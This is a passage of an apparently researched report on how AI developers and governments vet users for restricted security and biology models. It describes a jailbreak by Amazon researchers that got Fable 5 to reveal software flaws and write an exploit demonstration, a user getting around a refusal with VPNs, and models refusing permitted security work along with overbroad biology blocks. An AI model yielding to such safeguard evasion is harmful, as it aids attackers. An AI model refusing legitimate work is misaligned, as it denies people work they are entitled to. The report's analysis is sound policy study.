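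Anthropic answered that the restrictions were temporary and that it chose members by how much harm an attack on them could do. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research and labs group, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch. Choosing members by potential harm is a reasonable way to protect the public, but it favors large incumbents because a new security company rarely maintains code on which 100 million people depend. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might be the right long-term home for such work, but in October it was still choosing the members itself, with the US government joining the review for Specialized Access.

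The October opening addresses much of the criticism. A bug bounty hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for the same family of models that Apple and Microsoft received in April, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Money is still a modest barrier, because subscribers on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, have to buy usage credits to run Mythos. Small testing firms now have a published route to Red Team Access, whereas before October nobody outside Anthropic could see what would qualify a company for Mythos.

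She still gets much less than the first members kept. Defense Access blocks most offensive work, and she cannot apply for more as an individual. Security companies need Anthropic's approval for each product they want to build on Mythos, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios left open whether firms with early access would build products that others couldn't match. The published results count vulnerabilities and patches, so they can't show whether that happened.

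## Access programs for biology researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to AI for biology more tightly than for computer security. A freelance bug hunter can get a model from either company that refuses fewer requests after an ID check and a review, whereas OpenAI offers its biology model only to organizations, and Anthropic admitted its first life scientists by invitation. Mistakes in biology are also harder to undo. A maintainer can often patch a software flaw within days of learning about it, but tests, drugs or vaccines for a new pathogen take months or years to develop. Giving defenders a head start, which was the main argument for Project Glasswing, therefore helps less in biology.

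In the essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity group SecureBio urges governments and companies to build ways of checking biological safety before the capabilities arrive. It argues that policymakers usually react to AI risks only after a release, demonstration or jailbreak surprises them.

### Exemptions in 2025

Anthropic first activated a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The protections included classifiers to block help with biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's biology rules by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that Anthropic meant the classifiers to block only "a very narrow set of topics". Anthropic exempted some users with legitimate reasons to work on those topics after its staff vetted them manually. Manual vetting is workable when the blocked area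 is small and few people need an exemption, but it became inadequate a year later, when Anthropic blocked almost all of biology on its best public model.

In July 2025, OpenAI set up a more formal arrangement in connection with ChatGPT agent, its first product that it treated as High risk in biology. Under this arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons "or other acute risks", applies its usual usage policies and monitors for abuse. Before granting access, it considers the institution's biosafety and security controls, governance and planned work.

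Only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can take part, and they request an application through their account representative. This favors drug companies and large institutes over university labs whose members pay for their own subscriptions. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and called its approach conservative.

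### GPT-Rosalind

On April 16, 2026, OpenAI released a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes it as a model for drug discovery, genomics and protein engineering, and lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the equipment supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among its users. The announcement says that the model is more capable and that OpenAI tightly controls who may use it, but does not state which refusals OpenAI had relaxed.

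At first only Enterprise customers in the United States could qualify. OpenAI judged them on the public benefit of their research, their governance and their security. Its application form, *Request access*, requires the organization to have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. The organization may give access only to people with a defined and approved need, must be able to withdraw that access promptly, and must protect its accounts against takeover. The employee who submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate, then shows a government ID and supplies basic information about the business.

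These criteria assess how well an organization supervises its people and computers. They don't include a biosafety certificate or proof that the applicant's laboratory is equipped to handle dangerous organisms, although OpenAI's reviewers follow up after reading the form and may ask for more. The emphasis on supervision makes sense for a company worried that an employee of a legitimate customer will misuse the model, but the criteria measure scientific competence poorly and favor applicants with a compliance department. A professor with six students would have to rely on her university's procedures and depend on the university to apply.

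In April, researchers who were denied access to GPT-Rosalind lost fairly little. On LABBench2, a test of research tasks such as finding papers and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment, in which scientists copy a piece of DNA into another organism. OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools, so excluded researchers got some of the benefit.

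Another test suggests a larger advantage on specialized work. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences so that GPT-Rosalind could not have seen the answers in training. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence would do and around the 84th at writing new ones. But these rankings are based on the best of ten submissions, so a researcher who asked once would usually get a worse answer.

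OpenAI ended the preview on September 11, 2026, and opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices taking effect on October 5. Eligible organizations also get later versions as OpenAI releases them. In December, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, organizations still needed approval to use the model through the API. Scientists could download Rosalind Workbench, a research preview that brings together analysis tools. A related program, Rosalind Biodefense, supports public health teams and what OpenAI calls trusted developers, who use the model for work such as detecting outbreaks and developing treatments.

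### Fable 5's biology fallbacks

Anthropic put its restrictions on the general model instead. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it advertised the model's ability in drug discovery but sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected at once. According to HLTH (2026), a health industry news site, the weaker model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and only Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5. By August, biology questions went to the newer Opus 5.

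Anthropic argued that refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It therefore accepted a wide safety margin at first, blocking harmless requests that resembled risky ones.

To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Outside experts and staff commented on the draft. The company then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. These changes made up the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

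The reduction in fallbacks of all kinds varied widely by product. IntuitionLabs gives reductions of roughly 67% on the Claude website and app, 55% on Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform. People asking about symptoms and lab results mostly use the website and app. The change for developers may have been small because few of their blocked requests concerned biology, or because their biology requests were professional ones, which Anthropic continued to block. The figures don't show which explanation is correct.

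A fallback can also disrupt a research record. On Claude's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can choose to have a blocked request pause the conversation instead. The classifier also scans connected files and search results, so an attached paper can trigger a block that the question alone would not. Developers receive a refusal as a technically successful response with a special marker, and can set their software to retry with the weaker model. A lab that doesn't log which model answered could therefore attribute Opus 5's results to Fable 5. IntuitionLabs recommends recording the exact model and time of every call.

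Anthropic has continued to loosen the classifier. In early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most biology research tasks remained blocked.

Protein design is one example of what professionals without access miss. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, a common early step in making a drug. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. One target was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which kills many of the people it infects. A molecule that attaches to it could become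 a treatment, but Fable still passed molecular design requests to Opus.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its program for professionals, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. The first participants, all from US organizations, had enrolled by the end of August 2026. The program was still an invitation-only beta in early September, and Anthropic later introduced it more widely. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The program also covers Opus and Sonnet models.

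Members get biology safeguards adjusted for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a virologist in the program doesn't get access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Classifiers still check members' biology requests. IntuitionLabs, citing Anthropic's instructions for developers, reports that Mythos 5.1 checks for the same categories of risk as Fable 5, and infers that only the threshold differs for trusted users.

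Users reportedly receive either a yearly grant for standard professional use or a six-month grant, tied to one project, for high-risk work. The project grant is much more like a university biosafety committee's approval of an experiment than like anything in the companies' security programs. It would also let reviewers compare a user's requests with the approved project. If a scientist approved to study one virus began asking about another, the change would stand out, but it might not if the scientist had general permission.

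As in the security program, Anthropic keeps members' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor their use. This is awkward for drug companies, because the molecule they are asking about may be their most valuable secret. Anthropic lets eligible security customers keep zero data retention for now, but mentions no such exception for life scientists.

Access to a restricted model may matter less than having safeguards lifted. On Anthropic's test of designing new binding proteins within 24 hours, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed scored 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. A researcher approved only for an Opus model with fewer safeguards might therefore lose little on this task by not having Mythos 5.2. However, the comparison covers only one kind of work and comes from the company that sells both models.

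### Evidence of uplift

The central question is how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and the only randomized laboratory trial found that it helped little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet. From June to August 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of viral reverse genetics, the technique of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

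Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

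In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Participants with models also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. Only a handful of people in each group finished the workflow, too few to detect a modest difference in completion. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic benefit for beginners than against a moderate one.

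The models date from mid-2025, and Anthropic's recent claims concern much stronger systems. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also warned of misuse by sophisticated actors who know how to disguise their aims, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such actors already have laboratory skills, which the novices in the trial lacked. A model might help them design an experiment even if a beginner using it still could not keep cells alive.

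Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could match human specialists, using expert testers, automated evaluations and a tabletop exercise in which biologists with doctorates worked alongside AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic still kept the same restrictions on research biology.

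Outsiders have had trouble checking this. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong of the chemical and biological ("CB") finding for Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and admitted reduced confidence in its assessment. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment for biology. The reviewers also asked Anthropic to let the model use more computing power during tests, or justify the amount it allowed, because a model tested with too little may look weaker than it is.

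IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio did examine an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk assessment for chemical and biological weapons, along with 110 pages of additional material. The two accounts may refer to different documents or dates. SecureBio also found that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in its test set. That rate is high for one attempt, but about one prompt in 17 was not blocked, and an attacker can rephrase a question. The result measures how well the safeguards work, not how much damage an unblocked answer would do.

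### Anthropic's report of suspicious research

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases, from late 2025 to mid-2026, in which it thought scientists or state-backed groups had used Claude for potentially dangerous biology. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request in May from a user affiliated with a military research institute. The user wanted help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user used VPNs, which hide a person's location, to reach less restricted models.

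Other cases involved adapting highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals, experiments with the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and automated design of toxic venom peptides (short protein fragments). Anthropic banned some accounts and limited suspicious ones to older, weaker models. It shared its findings with governments and other AI developers but did not publicly name the scientists or their institutions, because naming them could endanger legitimate research.

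The headline of Leong's article goes further than this evidence supports. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon, and that the danger comes from specialized help given a little at a time. Anthropic also acknowledged that vaccine researchers use the same methods as someone engineering a harmful virus. The company's August post made a similar point about captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to design venom peptides could come from a drug project or a harmful one.

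The report met "some skepticism", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Anthropic's decision to withhold names is defensible, but it prevents other biologists from judging whether the projects were unusual in their fields. The chikungunya case is the most persuasive of the five because the user tried to get around the refusal. But a scientist who thought the refusal was a mistake might have done the same, and Anthropic's report can't show what the user intended to do with the virus.

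Some critics distrusted Anthropic's claims before the report. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux accused the company of making strong public claims about biological risk with poor public evidence that its models were competent at biology. He feared that this would invite heavy regulation and delay new medicines. In September, after he wrote, Anthropic published protein designs that outside laboratories confirmed worked, which weakens his point about competence. The designs are much weaker evidence about weapons, because a protein that attaches to a target in a dish is very different from a pathogen that spreads between people.

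The cases also show a limit of vetting. At least one of the flagged users was affiliated with a real research institute, and a check of identity and employer would have confirmed that affiliation. A reviewer could still have refused access because of the military connection or the proposed experiment, but only by judging the science and the institution's purpose. Novices with no affiliation would be much easier to turn away, but the trial found little uplift for novices.

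### Small labs and researchers abroad

Both companies admit that their safeguards obstruct useful work, so the dispute is about how much obstruction the risk justifies. Anthropic has a stronger case for blocking virology than for rerouting health and educational questions, as it initially did, because its later update showed that it could separate those questions from dangerous ones. IntuitionLabs reports that in June Anthropic had estimated that unnecessary interventions from all of Fable 5's safeguards affected under 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes programmers and office workers, so a structural biologist could have had nearly every session interrupted.

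Small labs have been able to get subsidized AI more easily than access to the restricted models. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 one-year seats to scientists around the world, with standard seats free and larger ones at $15 a month. Its AI for Science program gives free API credits to academic and nonprofit researchers, but Anthropic tells applicants that the credits do not cover models that aren't public. Recipients of the company's rare-disease grants are likewise limited to Opus or other generally available models approved for biology, according to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026).

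A small biotech company with a grant to develop a drug for a neglected disease might therefore have had free credits but still been unable to use Anthropic's strongest model to design a molecule. Price was a smaller obstacle than approval. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Anthropic already examines grant winners' projects, so it could review the winners for the verification program at the same time, leaving fewer of them with credits but no approval.

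Researchers outside the United States waited longer. OpenAI admitted only US customers to GPT-Rosalind for almost five months. On September 1 Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organizations and said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. A laboratory in Brazil has good reason to study chikungunya, which circulates there, but its location would have excluded it whatever its biosafety record. Location is easy to check but is weak evidence of a scientist's competence or intentions.

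These complaints are reasonable, but there is little evidence of their scale. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no counts of applicants or rejections when they announced GPT-Rosalind and Mythos 5.1. The clearest published reaction to Fable 5's launch came from AI researchers, who may not have needed its help with biology. The available evidence shows which groups the rules excluded, but not how many scientists lost useful work as a result or made do with Opus.

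### How DNA-synthesis firms screen customers

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches, staff ask what the customer wants it for and whether her institution is legitimate, and may refuse the order. Members keep the records for at least eight years, compared with Anthropic's usual 30 days.

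This system is closer to Wybitul's proposal than to the AI companies' programs, because the extra questions depend on what the customer orders, and most customers never face them. An AI company would find this harder to copy. A DNA order is a specific sequence that software can compare with a list, while a question about a virus can be asked in many ways, and its danger depends on what the person already knows.

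A DNA supplier, like an AI company, can't easily know what a customer has obtained elsewhere. A customer can therefore split a dangerous sequence into pieces and order them separately, which is the physical equivalent of a decomposition attack. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

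AI may weaken this screening too. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software missed them. The software's developers updated their products, but about 3% of the variants most likely to work still got through. DNA suppliers still provide a second barrier that AI companies can't replace. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model needs materials and laboratory skill to use it, and a supplier can stop the order even if the buyer used a model with no identity check.

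## Identity checks at Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google runs a trusted-access program for security teams called Fairwind, which also gives some defenders each new flagship model about two weeks before the public. By 2023, Microsoft was letting approved customers turn off some safeguards, long before OpenAI or Anthropic had a security program. Chinese law requires providers to identify ordinary chatbot users, but for a different purpose, and those users get no extra capabilities.

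### Google's Fairwind Program

On July 21, 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a lightweight general model it had fine-tuned to find, confirm and patch software flaws. Only governments and trusted partners would get it, through CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws in code. Popa and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that the limits were meant to give defenders a head start and reduce misuse, the same aims Anthropic had with Project Glasswing. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had not published its selection criteria or a date for general release.

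Google's own tests show why it was cautious. In two hours, its cloud security researchers used the model to find flaws in public APIs that would let an attacker run code on Google's systems, as well as a flaw in a sensitive service. The model then wrote an exploit that worked every time, despite two standard defenses against such attacks.

The same announcement contains an unusual example of over-refusal. Google compared models on finding flaws in code changes to Chrome, its own browser, but left out competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because their safeguards made them refuse the work. In a separate search of Chrome's V8 component, Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed flaws, the ordinary Flash model found 47 and Opus 4.6 found 36. The lack of newer competitors makes Google's results less impressive, because Opus 4.6 was far from the strongest rival by July.

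Google launched Fairwind on September 2 with a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The public can use the ordinary 3.8 Flash, which restricts offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The Cyber version has looser cybersecurity safeguards, so Google offers it only through Fairwind, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* (2026). Flynn writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that Google first admits governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others build on.

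Google checks organizations more than individual users. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, as it stood on November 28, 2026, describes background checks to verify applicants' security history and record of ethical operations, but no ID check on individual employees. Organizations must require phishing-resistant authentication for each user, track who uses the model and for what, and limit access to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Google therefore depends on its partners to notice dishonest employees, as OpenAI does with companies in Daybreak.

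Partners may use the models for authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis if the purpose is defensive or academic, but they may not share or resell access. Google describes a single set of conditions for all these uses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use separate tiers.

Organizations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, so they must be Google Cloud customers. A freelance penetration tester cannot join, even for purely defensive work, but could get OpenAI's Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access. Google lets any cloud customer run CodeMender with its public models. It also funds 35 "cyber clinics", which have given free hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities, Flynn writes. The clinics are a sensible response to the complaint that restricting models favors large organizations, because a school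 district may need someone to install a fix more than it needs a model that finds flaws.

Google said Fairwind had more than 650 partners at launch, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because only "a set of" Fairwind partners get the cyber models, according to Google DeepMind. Google has not published how many do, or how many applicants it turned down.

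Google's Chrome security team reported that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models, according to Help Net Security. This is the most useful result for defenders, though it is Google's own figure. Improving repairs was a sensible aim because Glasswing had found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. Vetted partners still need staff to review each patch before releasing it.

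### Two weeks ahead of the public

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, one of its larger models, on September 30. It is a general model for long programming, legal and financial tasks. At first, only selected Fairwind partners got access, and they could use it either alone or with CodeMender, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google had set no date for a public release.

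The restriction lasted 13 days. On October 13, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Subscribers to either Google's AI Pro or AI Ultra plan could use it, according to the Japanese site ケータイ Watch (2026, *Google「Gemini 4 Argon」の提供スタート、APIや企業向けに加えAI Ultra/Proユーザーも利用可能に*).

Google also released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity defenders first, in late October. On November 10 it opened the model to paying developers, businesses and AI Ultra subscribers, whose plan starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). To use Carbon in Google Search, a subscriber must be at least 18, live in a supported country and have a personal Google account. These conditions are ordinary for a paid consumer service and much lighter than a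 background check.

Two weeks is long enough for a well-staffed company to search its most exposed code and fix the worst flaws. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can do much less in that time, and Google gives governments and large operators priority over them. Hospitals and power companies also update their systems slowly, so they may still be running flawed software when the model reaches everyone else.

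Google's early release of Gemini 4 Carbon is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's restrictions on a model with similar scores. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on the ExploitGym hacking test, though the article sometimes confuses the names of the Gemini 4 models. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specially approved Red customers, scored 48.5%. The comparison is rough because the companies may have used different settings. Developers also often run such tests with safeguards off. If Google did, an ordinary Carbon subscriber would get much less help with hacking than the model gave in the test.

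Google says it strengthened its safeguards as Carbon's abilities grew. After November 10, Google no longer limited the model to organizations it had vetted, so those safeguards had to stop malicious subscribers. The change spares honest users the paperwork and gives Google less say over which security firms can use the model. But if an attacker gets past the safeguards, Google will have only an account and a payment record to trace them with.

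### Microsoft's modified content filters

Microsoft vetted customers for sensitive AI before any of these programs existed. Its Limited Access policy required companies to apply to use its facial recognition and its tools for copying a particular person's voice. Microsoft also required an application for OpenAI's models when it made them generally available through its Azure cloud in January 2023.

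Azure runs safety classifiers, called content filters, alongside the models. The filters check each prompt and answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they block anything rated medium or high. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, any customer could make the filters stricter, or loosen them to block only high-severity content. Customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off, or to have them label content without blocking it. Only "managed" customers, meaning those who already worked with a Microsoft account team, could apply, using a registration form.

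This is in effect a trusted-access program. For example, a company that moderates social media has to send the model the abusive posts it wants to catch, and Azure's default filters could block many of them. Microsoft could switch the filters off for that company alone. As with Daybreak Blue, the model keeps its trained refusals, so it may still decline an approved customer's requests.

The four categories don't include hacking or biology, so approval was of little use to a penetration tester or a virologist. It mainly helped businesses that handle offensive or distressing material. A customer wrongly admitted to work with such material could do less damage than one with an exploit or an altered virus, which may be why Microsoft could rely on an existing business relationship instead of asking for professional certificates.

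Microsoft could store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers with confidential data could apply on a separate form to stop the storage and human review. Anthropic, by contrast, generally makes data retention a condition of reduced safeguards.

Microsoft at first vetted customers broadly, but by 2025 it had dropped the registration requirement for most of its OpenAI models. It still required registration for modified filters, modified monitoring and a few of the strongest new models, including GPT-5. OpenAI likewise began with a broad organization check and later dropped it for most general models.

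### Meta and xAI

In 2025 Meta and xAI each set out how they would handle a dangerously capable model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published that February, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model reached its "high" risk threshold, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk. This policy treats hospital security staff and criminals alike as outsiders. It suits downloadable models better than models Meta hosts itself, because Meta could give defenders access to a hosted model before others.

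xAI came closer to the idea of access tiers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it suggested that it could offer the full functionality of a future Grok model only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. That was a possibility and not a program that a security researcher could apply to join.

Developers of weaker models also have less reason to vet users. On a general index of AI ability that Hindustan Times cited in November 2026, Carbon scored 59, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 50 and xAI's Grok 4.7 34. Low ability is a better excuse for xAI than for Meta, whose model scored closer to the leaders, though the index combines many kinds of task and is an imperfect guide to hacking ability.

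### Real-name rules in China

Chinese users usually have to identify themselves before using hosted AI services. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that provide services such as internet access, messaging and online publishing to obtain users' real identities, and to refuse service to people who won't give them. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, extended the identity requirement to AI. Providers must verify users by a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or a national online identity service. They may not let unverified users publish content through the service.

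In practice, a phone number is often enough to identify a user of a Chinese AI service. Chinese carriers register each number to a real person and have scanned new customers' faces since December 2019. The AI company may see only the number, but the authorities can trace it to a name. Users have little chance of staying anonymous, but they don't have to send a photo of their passport to another company, as OpenAI and Anthropic require for their checks.

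The rules are meant to make people answerable for what they write and publish. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion of state power and require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". A provider that finds someone using its service illegally must act, for example by warning the user or suspending the service, and must keep records and report to the authorities. The government dropped a separate real-name requirement that had appeared in an earlier draft of the measures, but the real-name rules from 2017 and 2023 still applied.

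Under these rules, verifying their identity gives users only ordinary access. The rules don't entitle a verified malware analyst to fewer refusals than a verified student, or require the provider to ask about her profession. The Chinese approach records the identities of many more users than a trusted-access program does, which could help investigators after an attack, but it doesn't help the provider tell defenders from attackers beforehand.

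The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't make a Chinese developer identify customers abroad.

### How the developers compare

The table lists the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of November 2026, Microsoft's as of 2025, and the Chinese rules that took effect between 2017 and 2023. It omits Meta and xAI because their 2025 frameworks describe what the companies might do with a future model, not conditions customers must meet.

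| Developer | Is identity checked? | Are refusals reduced for vetted users? | Is a separate model reserved for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind, and for some other models and features | Yes, for security and biology, depending on the model and tier | Yes, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind |
| Anthropic | Yes, for individuals and organizations in its verification programs, and for some ordinary accounts | Yes, for security and biology | Yes, Mythos, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable |
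| Google | Background checks on organizations in Fairwind | Yes, for security, with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Yes, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber; Argon and Carbon only for about two weeks |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Registration, for managed customers only | Filters off for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; the model's trained refusals remain | No; approved customers use the same models with different filters |
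| Chinese hosted services | Yes, for ordinary users, often by phone number | Not under the real-name rules | Not under the real-name rules |

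## The US government's role in deciding who gets access

In June 2026 the US government began directly influencing who could use the strongest American models. It barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license, which took both models offline for 18 days. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers first. Both restrictions had ended by July 9. Officials have since helped Anthropic vet some security and biology professionals.

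### The June 12 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a directive from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required a license to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

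Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its existing ID checks would have helped little, since only some users had to complete them and a driver's license doesn't prove citizenship. Verifying a company also didn't establish the nationality of the people using its account. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the restriction could extend to a customer's foreign staff and contractors who used a model through the customer's internal software, where Anthropic would see only the company's account.

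Americans therefore lost access too. GovCon Wire, citing the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5. The NSA had obtained it through Glasswing.

### What worried officials

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, foreigners could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere, despite the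 order.

Lutnick cited a broader concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported. Anthropic says he gave no details of the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House beforehand, S&P Global (2026) reported. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He attributed the government's technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

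The best argument for the order is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. If a simple request got past the safeguards within days of launch, officials had reason to ask whether a more sophisticated one would unlock the capabilities that Anthropic reserved for Glasswing.

Anthropic answered that jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, range from narrow ones that unblock one behavior to universal ones that unblock a whole class. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it thought Amazon's technique had let through only some of those. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic says CAISI later agreed that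 both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, but it might score high on ease of use because it took little more than a plain request. Officials and developers could still weigh those scores differently.

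### A new use of export law

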